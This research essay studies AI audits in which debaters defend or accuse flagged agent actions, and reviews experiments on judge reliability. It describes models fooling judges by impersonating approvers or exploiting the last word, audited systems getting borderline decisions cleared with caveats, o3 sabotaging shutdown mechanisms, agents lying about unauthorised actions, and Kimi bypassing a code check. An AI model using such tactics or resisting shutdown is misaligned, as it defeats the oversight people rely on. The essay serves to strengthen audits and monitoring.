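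The two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis because the experiment covered just five pairings. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the two null results, so the experiment cannot show whether one condition alone would be enough.

Even the better judges may depend on the critic more than these figures suggest, because the review covered only correct verdicts. When Qwen3.5-35B judged code, its recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. This gap arises partly because critics make their mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is often "just rubber stamping" the critic's better judgment, which is probably the source of much of the benefit.

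The critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer, so its choice of side was useful evidence even for a judge who ignored its reasons. A defender that must always argue for innocence gives the judge no such evidence, and a judge who always accepted its conclusion would clear every flag.

Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Extra rounds had not helped VulTrial either. These results suggest starting an audit with one statement from each side, which is also cheaper.

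### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about developments such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and black-hole imaging. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterward. They collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models.

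About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table shows the main results for people and for models that were not told what to believe. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
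| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

With consultancy, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, while their confidence rose. An auditor who reads only a defense could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

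The human judges' 16-point improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges, and a group that size could reach 57.6% by luck. A larger pool, which adds participants who read a debate before discussing it with others, provides better evidence. After the debate, 61.3% of that pool answered correctly, which would rarely happen by chance.

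After a debate, judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Among judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Auditors could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to another reviewer, although only a minority of judges were that confident.

Claude Sonnet 4's fall after debate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is suggestive at most. The same model's fall after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, is significant. This judge seems to have been vulnerable to persuasion in general.

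After debate, GPT-5.2 was still right more often than people (90.4% of the time against 57.6%). Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, which would make the models more accurate but leave them little to gain from debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks.

Earlier work fits this explanation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read, and debate helped both AI and human judges. Human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure in that study. In later studies where the judge could see everything, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

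So a defense should help more in an audit if the judge has not read the whole record. No model can know from training what a particular agent did in the case being audited, so the human judges in Carro's study may be the closer comparison for audits of long transcripts.

An audit judge also begins with a reason for suspicion, because a monitor has already raised a flag. Carro and colleagues tested a similar situation by instructing models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Hearing both sides moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it already held. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% before debate to 8.1% after it when the belief was false, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true.

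Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. Its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, though it was still wrong about four times out of five. These figures may partly reflect the models following the prompt's instruction to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave them strong reasons to change. But an audit prompt that presents the flag as established could have a similar effect, which would make it hard for the defense to correct a false alarm.

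### Several judges instead of one

Combining verdicts helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among groups of human judges, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. In groups that talked after reading the debate, the discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

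Ordinary statistics can explain a gain from voting. If three judges are each right 61.3% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 67% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are worse than chance. If three likewise independent judges are each right 44% of the time, their majority is right only 41% of the time.

Copies of one model do not make independent mistakes. Carro and colleagues built panels from Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies the true general belief and others the false one. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and larger panels did no better than small ones. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where most judges started with the true belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

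The copies tended to conform, and did so more readily when the other judges were wrong. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, so discussion favored the correct answer.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on seven-judge panels that mixed different models. The judges on these panels also had different personas, with invented ages and backgrounds, so the mix of models may not account for the whole gain. An audit is safer if it records each judge's vote before the judges read each other's opinions.

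### Discussion without assigned sides

One agent is assigned to defend the flagged behavior so that someone argues it was benign. But two agents without assigned sides might also make that argument, and neither would have to argue for something it thinks is false.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested such a procedure on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions to which two strong models had given different answers, only one of which was correct. The models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagreed. After reading each other's arguments, each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They continued until they agreed or reached five turns, and a weaker model then gave the final answer.

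On average, the weaker model was right 62.1% of the time after this discussion, compared with 19.6% without help. After a debate in which neither side could change its answer, it was right 49.2% of the time, no better than choosing between the two proposed answers at random. It was right 57.0% of the time after reading arguments that the two models had written without seeing each other's.

The judge contributed very little to the collaborative result. Where Jiang and colleagues counted, the two models reached an agreement in 607 cases, and the judge adopted it in 605. Always siding with the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more than the discussion achieved. An auditor would need to know which model was stronger to do this, but the comparison shows that the discussion did not produce better answers than the stronger model could give alone.

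The procedure also fails when the model with the right answer gives in. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and the judge almost never escapes it. The procedure's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues also assume that participants reason honestly, and say that both procedures are vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest participant. This matters more in an audit than for math questions, because one of the agents in an audit might have a reason to protect the system under investigation.

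In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had AI models discuss material much closer to an audit, without assigning any of them to accuse or defend. The material was 50 transcripts of AI agents at work, 25 of which contained hidden sabotage. Three small models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, each read a transcript and rated the agent's behavior from 0 (safe) to 10 (certainly harmful). They then discussed the transcript in short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a rating.

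In 19 of the 25 sabotage cases, the ratings the models agreed on were more accurate than the average of the ratings they had given separately. The models mostly kept the agreed rating when they later rated the transcript on their own.

No benign transcript received an average rating above 2.7 before discussion or above 2.8 after it, and no individual rating exceeded 5. Because there were no false alarms, the study cannot show whether discussion corrects them, but it does show that discussion can help weak monitors recognize sabotage.

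The study also measured improvement on sabotage cases alone, where any increase in suspicion makes the ratings more accurate. Monitors that became more suspicious of everything would therefore have improved too. The highest suspicion rating on benign transcripts barely changed, which is some evidence that this didn't happen. A proper test would use harder benign transcripts, in which the agents did odd things for good reasons.

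Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups made up of copies of one model on two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing research papers. In these groups, discussion did no better than averaging the copies' separate answers. The researchers did not repeat this test on the sabotage transcripts.

For audits, discussion without assigned sides is a serious alternative to a designated defense. It is simple and doesn't require any agent to argue against its own assessment. However, all the participants may overlook the benign explanation or drop it too early, which an assigned defense would prevent. Testing both designs on the same difficult flags could settle which works better, but the test would have to include benign cases that the monitors get wrong.

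### How debaters learn to exploit a judge

All of the judges so far heard from models that had not been trained to persuade them. Such training can change the result, because a model rewarded based on a judge's verdicts learns to say whatever convinces that judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an extreme example. Models were trained on grade-school math problems, with a model's judgment of their answers as the reward. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of answers were wrong but approved. Zhou could detect this only by checking the answers against a key that the judge was never given.

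In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style math problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge that assigned rewards. The judge did not change during training. Without an opponent, the solver's accuracy rose and then declined while its reward kept growing. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

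In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic of its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it sided with the solver in six votes, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver did not develop the impersonation trick. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not collapse afterward. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

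If a developer trains a defense by rewarding acquittals and nobody argues the other side, the defense may learn tricks that work on the judge, and acquittals will rise whether or not they are deserved. Training an accuser at the same time reduces this problem.

But the accuser can learn to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge preferred longer ones. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

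Telling the critic to be honest did not help for long. One prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received no reward for conceding.

When the judge could not reason before answering and was limited to fewer than fifty words, the critic easily swayed it by making up quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Allowing a rebuttal helped, bringing solver accuracy with this weakened judge close to what it was with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues may have found no benefit from rebuttals because their judges were stronger and their critics had not trained to win. An audit with a trained accuser should probably let the defense reply.

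In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on math problems. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more correct ones because the critic had learned to condemn every answer in strong, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

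In an audit, an accuser that learned to exploit having the last word would produce false alarms. If the defense had the last word, it could use the same strategy to get harmful actions cleared. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, or penalizing a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. They are unsure whether these fixes would work or only lead to subtler tricks.

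A developer can cause a similar problem without training anything. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, generated up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions and chose the one the judge rated highest. The chosen answers won more often but were less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further, although ten questions is a very small sample. Choosing the most persuasive of twenty defenses in an audit would carry the same risk.

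Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in a theoretical paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, call such exploitation "judge hacking". They argue that a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate toward a judge's systematic mistakes, whereas random mistakes are much harder to exploit. They suggest that a diverse jury may reduce the danger, since a trick that fools one judge may fail on another. The conformity in Carro's panels of identical models supports the emphasis on diversity, but the debaters in that study argued fixed statements and could not search for a jury's weaknesses.

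### Choosing a judge for an audit

Auditors could use the strongest available model as the judge, but they may prefer a weaker one because they trust it more or because the strongest model is the one under investigation. The choice then depends on how much the judge can check for itself and how easily the advocates can mislead it.

Developers can measure both misses and false alarms with planted harmful and benign cases. The judge should decide each case without arguments, after the accusation alone, and after both sides. It should also hear confident defenses of plainly harmful actions. If the judge clears many of these actions, the defense is likely to cause misses in real audits, even if it also removes many false alarms.

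Before that, it is worth asking the defense model for its own verdict on the planted cases, outside its assigned role and with no reward for acquittal. If its verdicts are no better than the judge's, Elasky's results suggest that its arguments will add little. If they are much better, the judge should see them along with the arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so an argument may convey only part of what the defense knows.

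In Carro's study, people gained more from debate than models did, but they started from much lower accuracy. People can take responsibility for a decision in a way that a model cannot, but they can't be expected to read three thousand flags a day. Models could reasonably judge flags that depend on checkable facts, provided they do well on the planted cases, while people judge the serious cases and those on which several different models disagree.

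A judge can also become less reliable while the audit is in use. If developers keep revising the defense to win more acquittals, its success rate will rise even if it has only learned to exploit the judge's weak points. Developers can detect this by keeping some planted cases unseen by the advocates and the judge, and checking the judge's verdicts on them after every revision.

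## What happens when the audited system answers its auditor

The judges in those experiments heard from models that had no part in the disputed events. An audited system that defends its own behavior has a stake in the outcome, and the auditor may have to reconsider its own verdict.

In May 2026, Rohit Krishnan tested how an audited system's reply changes its auditor's verdict. Krishnan, an engineer and economist according to Freethink's *Rohit Krishnan*, published the results on his blog, Strange Loop Canon.

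### Verdicts before and after a reply

The experiment had 150 cases about procurement, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents that describe an AI model's performance and known weaknesses). One model, the actor, made a decision and submitted evidence for it. Another model, the auditor, gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor replied and the auditor gave a final verdict. Krishnan did not guide what either model wrote.

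He built every case to be borderline but unsupported. In each, the actor had some admissible evidence, but not enough to establish everything the policy required.

In the model-card example, the actor wanted to certify a model for deployment. The model's overall score cleared the launch threshold, but the model did worse on support for small businesses. Under the policy, a weakness in one subgroup mattered unless the model card disclosed it or an approved mitigation covered it. The auditor first found that the evidence gave some support for certification but did not meet this requirement. The actor conceded that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that it was still reasonable to certify the model with the weakness explicitly disclosed, and that follow-up testing could address the weakness.

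After replies like this, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant in about one case in eight. Krishnan calls the pattern "caveat laundering". The missing requirement becomes a caveat, which sounds careful but lets the behavior pass. In the example, the actor used the language of the policy's two exceptions without meeting either. It only offered to disclose the weakness, and nobody had approved follow-up testing as a mitigation. The auditor could have enforced the requirement by withholding certification until the disclosure was in the model card.

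Krishnan's main measure is persuasion-induced false compliance. A case counts if the auditor first called the decision suspicious or noncompliant, the actor supplied no new admissible evidence, and the auditor finally judged the decision compliant, with or without caveats. The rate was 12%. When the actor could not reply, the auditor wrongly cleared none of 25 cases.

Krishnan then reminded the auditor to stay independent and to accept legitimate clarification, but not to accept confidence, urgency or a polished explanation in place of evidence. The reminder reduced persuasion-induced false compliance to 4%, and false compliance overall from about 11% to about 5%. All the remaining failures were in the model-card cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. The actor could then aim its reply at the exact question the auditor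 had left open.

These results are suggestive, but the comparison group is small. An auditor that wrongly clears 12% of cases would still judge 25 in a row correctly about 4% of the time. The post also doesn't name the models, so it is unclear whether current models would behave the same way.

### When a reply should change the verdict

Krishnan suggests that an auditor who objects that a requirement is unsupported should clear the decision in the final verdict only if the actor supplies admissible evidence for that requirement, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and explains why. In the model-card case, the auditor would have had to see the disclosure or state that the policy did not require it. Either way, a later reader could find out why the verdict changed.

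Human auditors already work under a similar rule. GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, part of the US government's auditing standards, requires auditors to seek comments from the officials they audit and include them in the report. If the comments conflict with a finding, the auditors must evaluate them. They change the report if the comments are valid and supported by "sufficient, appropriate evidence", and otherwise explain why they disagree.

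Krishnan himself objects that the rule is extremely strict. Its writers would have to foresee everything that might happen, which would remove much of the benefit of using a language model as the auditor. A reply may also contain real reasoning without new evidence, and it is unclear whether a different analysis of the same facts counts as new.

The objection is reasonable, because good rebuttals often contain no new facts. The language model that refuted Moutesidis's pilot result used only arithmetic, and it was right. In the deleted-log case, the settings file that lists logs as disposable was already in the project, so an auditor that insisted on new evidence would have to ignore the best defense available. A looser rule could let the auditor change its verdict if the reply points to a specific fact or step of reasoning that the auditor overlooked and can check. The actor's reply in the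 model-card case still wouldn't qualify, because it identified no mistake in the first verdict.

The rule also requires the actor to know the objection. GAO recommends giving officials the draft findings, but Krishnan's worst results came when the actor could see the auditor's full reasoning. The auditor could try telling the actor which requirement is unmet without showing how close the auditor came to accepting the evidence.

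### Who objects, and how

Krishnan's actor gave reasons, but auditors sometimes get objections without any. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested whether models give way to such objections. Models in twelve configurations played a senior associate at an accounting firm and estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for costs such as unpaid bills and warranty claims. The manufacturer had recorded less than the audit team expected. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it the figure was too high or too low, without saying why.

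The manufacturer's chief financial officer is the closest equivalent to an audited system. When the officer called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials, and the two configurations of Qwen, an open-weight model, did so in about a quarter.

Documents had much more influence. When the manufacturer's explanation came with three supporting documents from the start, the first estimates were closer to the manufacturer's figure in ten of the twelve configurations. In those ten, the difference was 20% to 70% of the gap between that figure and the audit team's expectation.

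Wang also included a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate, and the estimate barely changed in ten configurations. Krishnan's auditor had a second chance to decide whenever it received a reply, and Wang's result makes it less likely that this second chance alone explains the false clearances.

The same bare objection had more effect when it came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, or a reviewer at another firm. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. A judge might therefore defer more to a separate defense agent than to the audited system if it takes the agent for a neutral colleague. Telling the judge that the agent was assigned a side could reduce this risk.

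When the GPT-6 models and Opus moved, it was also almost always toward the more conservative estimate and away from the manufacturer's figure. If they are equally one-sided as judges in an AI audit, an accuser who simply insists that an action was harmful will sway them more than a defender who simply insists it was benign.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested objections that came with an argument, which Wang did not. Eight older models answered multiple-choice questions and then read another model's full reasoning for a different answer. On average, they gave up 45% of their correct answers and 66% of their wrong ones. When they instead compared the two arguments side by side, they gave up about 31% of the correct answers and 56% of the wrong ones. The models changed their answers less often in the comparison, and the drop was larger for correct answers than for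 wrong ones.

Newer models may be harder to sway, but the result still suggests a simple precaution. After the audited system replies, the people running the audit can give the accusation and the reply together to a new judge instead of asking the first auditor to reconsider.

An auditor may also adopt a conclusion just because it appears in the material it reviews. Krishnan makes a similar point with a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors' reports were less reliable when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. An AI auditor earns no fees, but it depends on what others put in its context.

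In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor scored 60.3% when working from raw documents, but only 4.1% when working from reports on the same episodes that included an earlier system's conclusion. Deleting the conclusion raised the score to 45.2%. The harm depended on the quality of the conclusion. Deleting it helped when GPT models had written the reports but made no difference when Claude models had. An audit could therefore give the judge the evidence in the audited system's reply separately from that system's verdict.

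### Measuring the benefit as well as the harm

Krishnan's experiment measures how often a defense causes misses, but it cannot measure how often a defense corrects false alarms, because every case was unsupported. A reply without new evidence could only leave the auditor's objection in place or make the verdict worse, and an auditor that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. In the terms used earlier, the 12% is roughly b, the share of true alarms that the defense clears. The share of false alarms it clears, a, is unknown.

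The reminder may have improved the auditor's results by making it better at recognizing evidence, or by making it less likely to change its judgment, whatever the evidence. Other experiments give some reason to suspect the second explanation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the reliable source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. In half of the questions, the suggested answer was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, so Opus was sometimes wrong to reject the suggestion.

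In the frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested, prompts that warned against deferring to users reduced that deference but also made the models less willing to follow reliable sources. Across the models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained small open-weight models. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer under unsupported pressure, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence. After they trained one Llama model to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, it dropped correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often.

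An experiment on audits could use the same two measurements. It might start with 200 pairs of flagged actions, each pairing a benign action with a harmful one that looks similar to the monitor. In one pair, an agent deletes a build log after two failed tests. In the benign version, the developer had seen the failures and asked for the log to be removed, and the agent reports the failures accurately. In the harmful version, nobody asked for the deletion, and the agent says that every test passed. The audited system would try to get the action cleared in both versions.

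Clearing the system should require a document the auditor has not seen in half of the benign cases, and only a better reading of the existing record in the other half. A strict new-evidence rule should leave false alarms uncorrected in the second half, so the experiment would show how much Krishnan's objection matters in practice.

The table gives results for four procedures, all invented except the 12% and 4% rates of wrongful clearance, which come from Krishnan's experiment. The last two columns apply the invented rates to the earlier example, in which auditors checked 10,000 projects and raised 3,069 false alarms and 51 true ones.

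| Procedure | False alarms cleared (of 200) | True alarms cleared (of 200) | False alarms left (of 3,069) | True alarms left (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look, no reply | 10 | 2 | 2,916 | 50 |
| Reply | 120 | 24 | 1,228 | 45 |
| Reply and reminder | 70 | 8 | 1,995 | 49 |
| Reply and new-evidence rule | 90 | 6 | 1,688 | 49 |

By Krishnan's measure, the reminder would look like a pure improvement, because it cuts wrongful clearances from 12% to 4%. With these numbers, it would prevent four true alarms from being cleared but leave 767 more false alarms to review. At 90 minutes each, those reviews would take about 1,150 hours. That may be worthwhile if a miss could be catastrophic, but an experiment without benign cases cannot reveal this tradeoff.

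Two hundred harmful cases would be enough to tell the two rates apart. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 17% for 24 wrongful clearances and from about 2% to 8% for eight. With 25 cases, the same rates would mean three wrongful clearances against one, which could easily be chance. To check for a threshold shift, the experiment would also need a stricter judge who hears no reply.

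Balanced tests of this kind already exist for monitors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) uses 50 cases per benchmark in which an agent's decision warrants disclosure to the user and 50 in which it does not. Its evidence-based method caught more of the decisions that warranted disclosure in all nine comparisons and raised fewer false alarms in eight. On one benchmark, one monitor still raised false alarms in 84% of the cases that did not warrant disclosure. A test without such cases could not have measured this.

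Two experiments in AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to defeat them, have measured both false alarms and misses when the acting model responds on its own behalf. In a small test with older models, Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes found that a debate halved the false alarms but doubled the misses, compared with a monitor that saw no argument. In *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control*, Pramod, Khoriaty and colleagues (2026) found that questioning the acting model raised the share of attacks caught in time from 72.6% to 79.5% at a fixed rate of false alarms. Most of that gain came from the question rather than the answer.

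### Agents that report themselves

The audited system can also report its own misbehavior before anyone flags it. Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published by OpenAI in March 2026). Across 15 test environments, the rate of attacks that succeeded without detection fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong.

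Self-reports also revealed attacks that outside monitors missed. Even a strong monitor, set to flag 5% of benign runs, missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. This suggests that a model can have information about its own conduct that does not show in its actions. That is the best argument for questioning the audited system.

An agent's defense is a very different kind of evidence from a self-report. The agent makes a self-report without knowing whether anyone has noticed its action, and it has been trained to report such actions even though the report counts against it. False self-reports are rare, so an auditor can give a self-report a lot of weight. But the agent defends itself after it has been accused, when a false answer could clear it. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes agents that had complete and true information about their own unauthorized actions and still lied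 about them.

After this training, an agent's silence is some evidence that its action was benign. If GPT-4.1 succeeded in its attacks about as often as before, roughly 6 in every 56 successful attacks, or 11%, went unreported. If a flagged action had a 50% chance of being harmful, the absence of a report would lower that chance to about 10%. This applies only to agents like those tested, most of which misbehaved because their instructions told them to. Lee and colleagues also searched for instructions that would defeat self-reporting and found that it was not fully robust. They found that combining it with a monitor worked best.

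Training the same model to defend itself could undo this benefit. If developers reward it for winning acquittals, it may learn to stop reporting its own misbehavior, since a report makes acquittal less likely. A separate agent could argue the defense instead, while the audited system acts as a witness whose statements both sides can check.

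## Testing benign explanations in real investigations of AI behavior

Researchers and AI companies have already argued over whether real models misbehaved for benign reasons, although nobody was assigned to defend the behavior. Some tested the benign explanation by changing the situation slightly and running the model again. Such tests give a judge evidence to check, as running the code did for bug reports, but their results are easier to misread.

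### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, had language models solve simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still did so in some runs when the instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down".

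Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive, although Palisade treated a survival drive as only one hypothesis. A team at Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation, that the user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied the instructions, and ran each version 1,000 times.

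| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown message arrives after the problems are finished | 100% |

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. A model that first tried to save its answers failed this test, so Gemini, which complied in 7% of runs, did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

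The threat of replacement is the most informative of these changes. If Gemini had resisted shutdown to survive, the threat should have made it resist more, but compliance stayed at 100%. The model's written reasoning also fit the benign explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress.

Palisade's later and much larger study shows that clearer instructions do not always stop models from resisting shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. That instruction is hard to call ambiguous. Models also obeyed it less often when it appeared in the system prompt,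 the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Moving an instruction does not make its wording less clear, so ambiguity alone does not explain the difference.

The DeepMind team had already tried some of Palisade's clearer prompts in its own test, but some resistance remained. The team took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, and said its own prompts might fail in another environment.

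### What the critics disputed

Some commenters thought the main concern remained even if the benign explanation was correct. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its math problems has worked out that staying on helps it reach its goal. Staying on helps with almost any goal, so theorists have long expected capable AI systems to resist shutdown even if they place no value on survival. They call this instrumental convergence. An explicit instruction may outweigh this reasoning in one test, but developers cannot list every harmful step that a model might find useful.

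A member of the DeepMind team replied that the source of the goal matters. If a model resists shutdown only because of the task a user has just set, the user can also set limits in plain language. A model that keeps its own goal across tasks would be much harder to control. The critic thought this made little difference, because a model that resists shutdown in every new task, since staying on helps it finish, is about as dangerous as one with a lasting goal.

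Another commenter doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous, arguing that a student who has agreed to hand over a pen during a quiz would not hide it. The DeepMind team compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player assumes this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning offers some support for this comparison. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite being told in advance to allow shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

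The two sides were partly arguing about different accusations. The first is that the models want to survive, and the DeepMind results are good evidence against it for the three models tested. The second is that models will override an instruction in order to finish a task, and Palisade's results under explicit instructions support it. Refuting the first does not answer the second, so an audit should require the accuser to state exactly what it alleges.

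### Model forensics

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, later developed this kind of test into a general method with Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz. They first called it model incrimination and now call it model forensics. *Model Incrimination* (2026) describes six environments in which investigators can practice finding out why models do worrying things they weren't instructed to do.

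In this protocol, investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to collect possible explanations. They then test each explanation by changing the prompt or the environment in a way that should affect the behavior if the explanation is right. Nobody knows the model's true motive, so investigators look for independent experiments that support the same explanation.

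A model's motive matters because it affects which remedy will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the method, gives the example of a model that deletes code used to oversee it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight will look for a way around the filter. The essay defines misalignment as knowingly violating what the user intended, and a mistake as causing harm without realizing it.

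The essay also lists ten worrying behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had taken the planted text for a kind of attack it had learned in training to ignore. The list shows that benign explanations are sometimes right, but it can't show how often, because the cases were chosen to make that point.

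### A model that avoided work

One investigation concerned Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to add an automatic check to a code library, add a small marker file and commit the changes. The check looked for type errors, where code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already contained many of these errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

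An accuser would say that Kimi cheated to avoid the work, citing remarks in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. A defender could answer that Kimi misunderstood the task and thought it should leave old errors alone.

These accounts make different predictions. If Kimi was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the investigators removed errors. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, then when asked about the situation as an outsider, it should sometimes say that the errors should stay. It never did, so the misunderstanding defense failed.

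The investigators then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, with a narrow option that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would reveal it. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow option more often after cheating than after doing the work properly, but Kimi did not. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warns that this could easily be wrong. Kimi might have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

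The absence of a cover-up is weak evidence for the defense unless most guilty models would attempt one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model knew it was doing wrong, and that 40% of models that knew would reveal themselves by choosing the narrow review. If the model shows no sign of a cover-up, the chance that it knew falls only to 37.5%.

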